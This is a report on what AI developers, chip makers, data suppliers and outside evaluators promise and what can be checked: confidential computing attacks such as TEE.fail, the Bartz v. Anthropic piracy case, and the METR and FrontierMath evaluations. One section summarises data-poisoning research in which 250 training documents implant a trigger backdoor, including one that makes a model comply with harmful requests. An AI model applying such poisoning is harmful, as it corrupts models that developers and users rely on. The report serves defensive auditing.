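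If confidential computing slows a provider's GPUs by 39%, the provider needs about 1.64 times as many (1 / (1 − 0.39)) to serve the same customers, compared with 1.03 times as many at 3%. A provider with badly configured software would therefore save a lot of money by promising confidential computing and secretly switching it off. Its customers would get the same answers, only faster. Attestation makes this cheating much harder, provided the customers check the reports.

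Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks low. Their paired tests are sound, though, and they report poor results as well as good ones. They did not test whether the protections are secure, how long attestation takes, or how models perform across several servers. The last omission matters for the largest models because, with the protections on, a GPU can't exchange data directly with a network card, so traffic between servers must take a slower route through the processors.

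Nvidia also acknowledges in *Limitations and Open Questions* that the reference design does not solve deployment at scale, and that the developer has to build and maintain a whole operating-system image. The design suits a bank with a few servers better than a developer with several data centres.

The technology has improved quickly. According to Nvidia's release notes, the previous generation, Hopper (which includes the H100), had a protected mode for several GPUs that left the links between them unencrypted. Blackwell can encrypt those links. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newest generation, Rubin, will protect a whole rack of chips at close to normal speed.

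### What physical access changes

In the bank example, the party that must not read the weights has physical access to the servers, which are in its own building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to obtain attestation keys from fully updated machines.

Somebody with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report about software that never ran in a TEE. The report would have a genuine signature and the right measurements, so the verifier would accept it and the key store would release the model's decryption key. The manufacturer can revoke the attestation key once somebody discovers the theft, but by then the attacker may have the weights.

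The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Nvidia also lists physical attack among its exclusions. A company may still fix a flaw that it excludes. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD released a fix in December 2025 for a different physical-access flaw that was also outside its threat model.

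The companies' replies are consistent with their technical documents, but customers may have read broader claims elsewhere. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes an Nvidia claim of protection against cloud providers "or anyone with physical access to the servers". It also counts more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances were similarly confusing, misleading or false. A buyer relying on the broader claim should ask for it as a warranty.

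Anthropic advises roughly RAND's security level SL4 for the most dangerous models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's report, a TEE at that level should include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD don't offer protection against attacks like TEE.fail, so whoever runs the building has to protect against them with locked racks, cameras and guards.

ANSSI considers confidential computing too weak to stop a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack, even without physical access. Tom's Hardware's 2026 article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* supports this concern. It reported a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. ANSSI also notes that no recognised certification scheme covers this use of trusted execution environments (TEEs). It still recommends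 switching the protections on as an extra layer, because they make many attacks harder.

Its advice to customers who distrust their cloud provider is to choose another provider or use their own hardware in a secure building. Using its own hardware protects the bank's documents but makes the developer's problem worse, because the bank then holds the weights.

Self-hosting does allow more complete attestation. ANSSI found that no cloud company let customers check the whole start-up sequence of a confidential virtual machine, because the company supplies some of the early software. Customers with their own servers can avoid this gap. A developer may therefore have to choose between a cloud with gaps in its attestation reports and a customer's server, where the reports are more complete but the owner can open the case.

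### Proof of Cloud

A standard attestation report doesn't show where the chip is, which makes a stolen attestation key more dangerous. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip of the right type, a thief may be able to use a key from a server in their own workshop instead of breaking into the data centre that is supposed to run the model.

The verifier could instead accept only particular chips. Attestation reports can include a chip's unique identity, so an inspector could list the chips in a guarded room's servers. The verifier could then reject all others. But someone would have to update the list after every repair and make sure that nobody moved a listed server.

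Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, automate part of this check. They add a second signed report from a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security component that records how a computer started. In a cloud, the TPM can be a virtual one that the cloud company provides. The check works as follows:

1. The processor signs its usual report, and the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate.
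2. The TPM signs a report on the same start-up, and that signature leads back to the cloud company's certificate.
3. The verifier compares the measurements in the two reports and checks that both came from the same physical machine.

Someone who runs the software in a workshop can produce the processor report but should not be able to produce a matching TPM report. The link between the two reports is meant to prevent them from combining a processor report from the workshop with a TPM report from a real data centre.

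The researchers built a prototype on Intel machines in Google's cloud. AMD's processors lack a feature the method needs to record software loaded after launch. The researchers also prove mathematically that the method works even if the software on the host is malicious. The proof assumes, among other things, that the cloud company protects its servers from physical attack and issues certificates only for its own machines.

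One argument for assuming that a cloud company won't attack the servers it hosts is that it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is weaker for a host with few other cloud customers, as with Anthropic's weights in Colossus 1. Proof of Cloud would show which company certified the server, but not whether that company's technicians are honest.

Certifying the building helps little in the bank's case, because the bank would be certifying its own. The developer and the bank could instead put the servers in a data centre run by a third company that has no interest in the weights or the documents.

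### Who is left to trust

The list begins with at least two chip makers. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection requires a protected processor, such as one from Intel or AMD. A serious flaw in either the GPU or the processor can expose the weights.

Verifying Nvidia's chips relies partly on Nvidia itself. Intel's *GPU attestation* describes a service that checks the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Nvidia also runs the services that publish the correct measurements for its firmware and list revoked certificates. A developer that did the checking on its own computers would still rely on Nvidia's certificates and published measurements. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls Nvidia's system a major step forward but concludes that its proprietary components still make security analysis difficult.

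According to ANSSI, possible attackers include anyone who could copy the manufacturer's secret keys or coerce a supplier. A commercial bank may accept that risk, even if a rival of the United States would not.

The table sets out what each trusted party could do wrong, and which evidence or contract terms would help.

| Trusted party | What could go wrong | Evidence to ask for | Useful contract term |
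|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It ships a flawed chip or loses control of its signing keys. | Independent security research | A duty to disclose flaws and supply patches, for buyers with enough bargaining power |
| Key-release administrator | They approve unsafe software or give the key to the wrong machine. | Logs of every approval and release, and a second person's approval | A duty to report any unauthorised release at once |
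| Software author | They leave a flaw in the program or hide a leak in it. | Source review and a reproducible build | A warranty that the program matches the reviewed code |
| Data-centre guard | They let someone open a server. | Surprise inspections, camera records and, in a cloud, Proof of Cloud | Access restrictions, audit rights and damages |

The chip maker is the hardest of these parties to bind by contract, because a developer can replace a key administrator or move to another data centre but has few alternatives to Nvidia, Intel and AMD. Intel's notice about TEE.fail includes the standard warning that no product "can be absolutely secure", which is true but gives the developer no basis for a legal claim.

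Cloud companies have gone further in putting their promises in writing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon's service terms for Nitro include the guarantee that Amazon staff cannot access it. A developer that hosts its model on Nitro has this contractual promise as well as NCC Group's review.

When a model runs in a bank's own data centre, the guards work for the bank. The developer can ask for a contract with audit rights and heavy damages, and a large bank has the assets to pay those damages and a banking licence it could lose. The same contract with a new company would give the developer much less protection, even if the company's servers produced identical attestation reports.

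## What data suppliers promise about training data and what can be checked

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect a model's weights, but the weights depend on training data that mostly came from other people. Developers copy public web pages, buy collections from publishers and data brokers, and pay contractors to write and grade example answers. A developer that buys data usually relies on the seller's warranties because it can't watch how the seller collects the data.

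A data supply contract might contain the following clause. It is invented, but it covers the usual subjects:

"Supplier warrants that it obtained the Data lawfully and may license it for training AI models; that the people who wrote or appear in it have given any consent the law requires; and that the Data contains no illegal material, no questions from the tests listed in Schedule B, and nothing that anyone has inserted or altered to change a model's behaviour."

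| Promise | Can the buyer check it from the files alone? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful origin | No. A pirated book has the same text as a bought one. | Licences, invoices and download logs |
| Consent | No. A file can contain a person's words without any sign of what they agreed to. | Signed forms, and calls to some of the people who signed them |
| No illegal material | Partly. Software can find copies of known illegal images, but is less reliable on new ones. | Records of the supplier's own filtering |
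| No test questions | Partly. A search finds exact copies of published questions, but can miss paraphrases and can't look for secret ones. | A search by the test's owner |
| No tampering | Rarely. The buyer would have to know what the inserted material looks like. | Records of who wrote and edited each document |

Test questions can also reach a developer through its evaluators, which the next section covers.

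### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company built its library. In early 2021 a cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. Anthropic then took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it instead bought millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

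The court judged three uses of the books separately:

- Training language models on them was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, because it was highly "transformative".
- Scanning the bought books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, even though Anthropic used some of them for training.

Judge William Alsup doubted that any later use could justify pirating a book that was available to buy, but he left the question open. The ruling also does not settle whether reproducing the authors' books for users would be lawful, because they had not alleged that Claude did this.

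The legality of a copy in the library therefore depended on how Anthropic had obtained it. Footnotes in the court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) list five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* and at least one made by scanning a print book. The original files may have contained clues to their source, since a scan includes images of the pages. But before training, Anthropic removed headers and page numbers from the books it had chosen and converted the text into numbers. After that, a pirated copy and a bought one would be almost identical, so an inspector with only the training files could not tell which one Anthropic had paid for.

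The evidence about origin came from emails, testimony and internal documents, many of which became public only because of the lawsuit. It was still incomplete. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, but took it back in April 2025, and the dispute over it was unresolved when the court ruled. The judge held the gaps against Anthropic because the company had to prove fair use. A data buyer could similarly require in its contract that the supplier prove lawful origin in a dispute.

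### What the settlement paid for and what it promised

Anthropic settled before trial. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers listed books from LibGen and PiLiMi. Under it, Anthropic pays $1.5 billion in four instalments, plus interest on the last two, and a further $3,000 for each book added to the list above 500,000. The list is much shorter than seven million because many files were duplicates or not books, and many titles were not registered with the US Copyright Office, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*.

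The authors and publishers gave up their claims over Anthropic's use of those books up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims over the output of its models. Under the agreement, the release is not "a license to torrent, scan, or train AI models".

The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books on the list. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

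Some evidence missing from the lawsuit is still missing, and the settlement substitutes promises for it. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, lists two. Anthropic certifies that it used no LibGen or PiLiMi material in any commercial model, and it agrees to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them. It must confirm the destruction in writing to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025).

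The court had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of both collections. The certification can still be true if none of those models became a product, but outsiders can't check whether any did. The certification, as Lieff Cabraser summarises it, also doesn't mention Books3. Destruction is even harder to check, because searching some disks can't show that there are no copies on others.

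Anthropic couldn't recover any of the cost from a supplier, because the books came from pirate libraries, which give no warranties. If a data broker had sold it the books with a warranty of lawful origin, Anthropic could have tried to recover the money, but a small broker would soon have run out of funds, since 10,000 pirated titles at $3,000 each would cost $30 million. Some developers promise to cover their customers' copyright losses, and a later section discusses these indemnities.

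### Data that people write to order

Developers also pay specialist companies to recruit people who write questions, grade answers and correct a model's mistakes. The supplier typically promises that qualified people did the work. In June 2025 *Inc.* magazine reported on internal documents about a Google project at Scale AI, one of the largest of these companies. Contributors who were supposed to be experts had submitted gibberish, false information and text from chatbots. Scale replied that it had safeguards to remove such work before customers received it.

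Google could have spotted gibberish in the files, but it would have had more trouble spotting a fluent answer from a chatbot, because the promise is about who wrote the text, and a chatbot's text may be good. A buyer can get better evidence by checking contributors' identities, recording how they compose their answers, or giving the same question to two people who don't know each other.

Careless contributors mostly waste money, but a malicious one could sabotage a model by slipping harmful examples into its training data. Data-labelling contractors sometimes abuse their access, as they did with Mythos Preview.

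### Why reading a sample misses rare documents

Poisoning means adding documents to training data to corrupt a model. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned training documents an attacker needs to change a language model's behaviour. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

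The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The practical danger is less clear. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one may need more documents. The leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers do before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

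The researchers also tested fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses much smaller datasets, often written by contractors. In these tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

A buyer who reads documents at random faces the same arithmetic as an inspector who tests servers at random, but with much worse odds. If a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the chance of finding at least one by reading 100,000 is

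1 − (1 − 250 / 100,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, the buyer would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At two minutes each, that is 40,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person. If readers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, the 22% chance falls to about 12%.

A quality warranty stated as a percentage is little help here. A supplier that promised 99.9% clean documents could keep its promise and still deliver 100,000 bad ones in this collection, which is 400 times as many as the experiment needed.

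Software can scan every document instead of a sample and would probably have caught the gibberish, so it is the better first check. But it finds only the kinds of material its developers thought to look for. If buyers knew who supplied each document, they could narrow the search to the sources they trust least.

### Signed records and commitments

A signed provenance record states where a document came from, when it was collected and under what licence. Each company that handles the document can add its own signed entry. If the buyer finds a poisoned document, they can trace it to its source and remove everything else from that source.

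The signature on a provenance record shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. A broker can download a book from LibGen and state in a signed record that it bought the book from the publisher. A provenance record is therefore still a promise, but it is more useful than a general warranty because it ties a named signer to a particular document.

A cryptographic commitment prevents the supplier or developer from changing the dataset later without detection. For a large collection, the usual method is a hash tree:

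1. The developer computes a fingerprint of each document.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint of each pair.
3. It repeats this until one fingerprint is left, called the root, and publishes the root before training.

To show later that a document was in the collection, the developer reveals the document and the fingerprints needed to recompute the root. For 100 million documents, that takes 27 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte at the common size of 32 bytes each. If an auditor has confirmed that the fingerprints are in numerical order, the developer can also show that a document is absent by revealing the two adjacent fingerprints that its fingerprint would fall between. This works only for exact copies, because changing a single comma changes the fingerprint.

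If Anthropic had committed to the training data for each model, it could not have altered the list of books afterwards. The books' authors would still have needed a court order or a contract to make it reveal the list, and evidence that it had trained the model on that data.

### Attested datasets and proofs of training

Hardware attestation can supply some of that evidence. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agreed operation inside a trusted execution environment and signs a report with fingerprints of the input data and the result. A supplier could use it to count how many files match a list of known illegal images, and the buyer would learn the count without seeing the files. A developer could use it to show that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset.

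Large datasets don't fit in the TEE's protected memory, so the machine has to read documents from an ordinary disk, where its owner could swap them. PAL\*M therefore takes a fingerprint, h, of each document together with its position in the dataset as the document enters the TEE. It multiplies these fingerprints and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime number, q:

dataset fingerprint = h(document 1, 1) × h(document 2, 2) × … mod q

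Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so training software can read the documents in random order, as it usually does, and still compute the expected fingerprint. Replacing a document changes the fingerprint.

The researchers timed PAL\*M on a server with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. The table gives the extra time compared with the same work in a TEE without PAL\*M.

| Work | Extra time, data in protected memory | Extra time, data on disk |
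|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on a dataset of books | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preparing 1% of that dataset for training | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2, a small language model | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 1.4% |

With the data on disk, fingerprinting takes roughly 2.4 milliseconds per document, regardless of the computation that follows. This adds a lot to a quick calculation but little to training. Fingerprinting increased the time to compute the statistics from 332 to 577 minutes, and the time to train GPT-2 from 401 to 425 minutes. Chantasantitam and colleagues' headline figure of less than 11% for "common operations" leaves out the work on datasets, which is what a data buyer would mainly want. But the supplier does this work only once per dataset, so an extra four hours is probably acceptable.

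The bigger limitation is scale, since GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and fits on one GPU, whereas leading developers train on many thousands at once. The researchers leave attestation of training across several machines to future work. Like the chip makers, they exclude physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Other tools are also immature. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* advised against using AICert, a tool for verifiable training, in production because it was still under development in August 2025.

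A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need to trust the chip, but it would require far more computation. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2024 result of about 15 minutes for one training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Repeating randomly chosen parts of the training, as in the proposed checks between states, is more realistic for large models, but the verifier's computers then need access to the data.

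None of these methods shows that the original collection was lawful. The measurements begin when a file reaches the machine, and Anthropic's piracy happened before that. PAL\*M could have produced an accurate report on a dataset containing the pirated copies of *The Herd*. Even a complete and accurate log of every download would not have shown whether the collection was lawful, because somebody still had to decide what the law allowed. Before June 2025, Anthropic could not be sure that the court would accept its scanning of bought books, let alone its library of pirated ones.

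### Public summaries in the EU and California

The EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement in the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, who must use a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by August 2025. California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems available to people in the state.

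| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The names of the crawlers, when they collected data, and the domains that supplied the most content (the top 10% for large companies) | The sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Bought data | Whether the provider licensed data from rights holders, and a general description of other private datasets | Whether the developer bought or licensed any datasets |
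| Copyright | How the provider respects owners' requests not to use their work | Whether the datasets include copyrighted material |
| Personal data | Whether the provider trained on data from its users | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | No designated agency |

The EU summary is more useful to someone who wants to check a claim. The owner of a listed website can compare the entry with the site's server logs. The AI Office can also demand information from a provider and fine it, but the office is not expected under the Act to check copyright compliance work by work. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. Neither law requires an independent auditor to compare the summary with the data.

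An accurate summary under either law might not have revealed Anthropic's pirated library. The summaries cover the data used to train a model, while the court objected to the library itself, including books never used for training. If the certification in the settlement is true, summaries for Anthropic's commercial models could correctly omit LibGen and PiLiMi, the two collections for which it is paying $1.5 billion.

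## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Public summaries give outsiders little to check, but some developers let outside evaluators test models, read internal documents and interview staff. The evaluators then publish as much of what they found as their agreement with the developer allows. Readers who can't see the evidence still have to rely on someone else's account, and the terms of the agreement largely determine how much more reliable the evaluator's account is than the developer's.

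### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the evaluator METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, and by how much. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

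METR saw a lot of Anthropic's data. Its list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

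The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

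Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

That conclusion also draws on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster.

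The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how a leading company trains models more quickly would be valuable to its competitors, and a faster race could also be bad for safety. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any good evidence about the speed of AI research, and Anthropic alone decided how far to apply it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

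### The August risk report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. In the same version, Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

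METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but most readers would have taken it to mean well below 2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

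The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold there. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

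METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Some of the doubt is about the baseline, since METR measured the acceleration against March 2024 to October 2025. If that was a slow period for Anthropic, progress at twice that rate would be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

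Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

### What a reader can check

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast. | The trend for released models, which outsiders can test | The scores of unreleased models, which METR got from Anthropic |
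| Growth in training compute doesn't explain it. | Very little | METR's reading of Anthropic's records |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. | Only that METR calls this uncertain | METR's judgement of the interviews and redacted data |
| No bottleneck is holding progress back. | Nothing, because Anthropic redacted the analysis | METR's judgement |
| The August report understated the acceleration. | The public wording, against the private lines that METR quotes | That those lines fairly represent the private version |

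The last conclusion is the easiest to check. The quotations from Anthropic's private report are almost certainly accurate, because Anthropic could have redacted them and did not.

The benchmark trend is harder to check because it depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue for a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The internal scores make that reading much less plausible, but readers have to trust that Anthropic recorded them correctly and that METR analysed them well.

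With an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best evidence about its research was also the hardest to publish. Anthropic attributed the model's unusually fast improvement to human researchers, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this was what it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

Before METR published its assessment, Cotra had argued against this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell competent evaluators from lenient ones. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, although METR did publish a table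 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### FrontierMath

In an earlier dispute, the evaluator at first couldn't even disclose its agreement with the developer. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the best models of the time almost always failed. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

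Epoch said the following month that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch was preparing 50 more problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who would receive them.

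A verbal promise not to train on the test problems is weaker than a written warranty, even if both sides are honest, because nobody has settled what the promise covers. A developer that never trains on the problems might still use them to choose between several versions of a model. That would tend to raise the chosen version's score, and the two sides could disagree about whether it broke the agreement.

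The withheld problems could test whether a model did better on the material that OpenAI had seen. The test is fairly coarse. Suppose a model truly solves 25% of both sets. On 50 problems, chance alone could easily produce a score anywhere between 13% and 37%, because the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6 percentage points

With 250 problems in the other set, the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would therefore detect a model that had memorised many of the solutions, but not one whose score had risen by only five points because of them. Even a large gap would not show that the model had memorised solutions, since the withheld problems might be harder.

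Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than OpenAI's score. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI had used an earlier selection of problems and might have given the model more computing power or better tools. The difference in scores is a reason for customers to ask who ran a test and on which version of the model.

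Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors, and promised to be clearer about funding and access in future projects. Epoch has made two main changes. It now discloses the conflict of interest by stating OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark. It also withholds 20 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, a harder set added in 2025, to use as a control group. OpenAI still has access to the rest.

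### The terms that decide what an evaluation is worth

Evaluators' agreements with developers are mostly private, but METR discloses some of its terms. Besides the acceleration assessment, three of its 2026 publications are useful for comparison: *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

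| Work | What METR saw | What the developer could withhold | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, March | Anthropic's unredacted report and other materials | Passages in the public version of that report | The reasons for five redactions, and whether they were justified |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence, at four companies | Non-public evidence | It marked any case where redacted information mattered to its conclusions |
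| Misalignment review, October | Only the internal version of the August Risk Report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. To test Fable's protection against misuse, it needs the product with its safeguards on. To find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, it needs the same model with the safeguards removed. To test a claim about how the company makes decisions, it needs access to documents and staff, and the model is of little use. The October reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not check its facts against any other source.

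If an evaluator can't see something itself, it may ask the developer. Before the release of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Auditors call such answers representations. They are useful because a false one would be a clear lie by an identifiable company, but METR's conclusion then depends partly on the word of the company it is evaluating.

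An evaluator can follow only as many leads as time allows. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its work at Anthropic. The original plan included a check on how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. More time would not have helped, because METR had no right to insist that the check continue.

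Confidentiality terms let developers share secrets they would otherwise keep, but they also limit scrutiny inside the evaluator. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". So few people see evidence at the strictest level that the evaluator's staff may be unable to check a colleague's reading of it.

Developers have a legitimate reason to review drafts, because evaluators make factual mistakes. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and improved part of their method after hearing from Anthropic, but changed none of their conclusions. Redaction is riskier, but readers can allow for it if they know where it happened. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers would not have known that the published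 evidence was the weaker part of the case.

A veto over publication is worse, even when the developer never uses it. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and blocks two of the critical ones. The public sees two critical reviews out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%, and a statement in each of the eight that the company changed nothing would be true. A right to withdraw quietly has a similar effect. METR discloses that companies in the Frontier Risk Report pilot had this right, that METR contested few of their redactions, and that METR left out some unflattering claims.

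The terms have improved since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

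### Payment and independence

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee from the companies it evaluates. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, an auditor's wish to be hired again. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it used mostly to analyse data in the Anthropic assessment. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate.

METR still needs the companies' cooperation, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Leading AI companies often want to hire people with the skills to evaluate them, so such conflicts will probably recur.

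METR's record is some evidence that it can resist the pressure. METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year. But readers can't tell from the published criticism what METR chose to leave out, and an evaluator in a less secure position might have softened its criticism.

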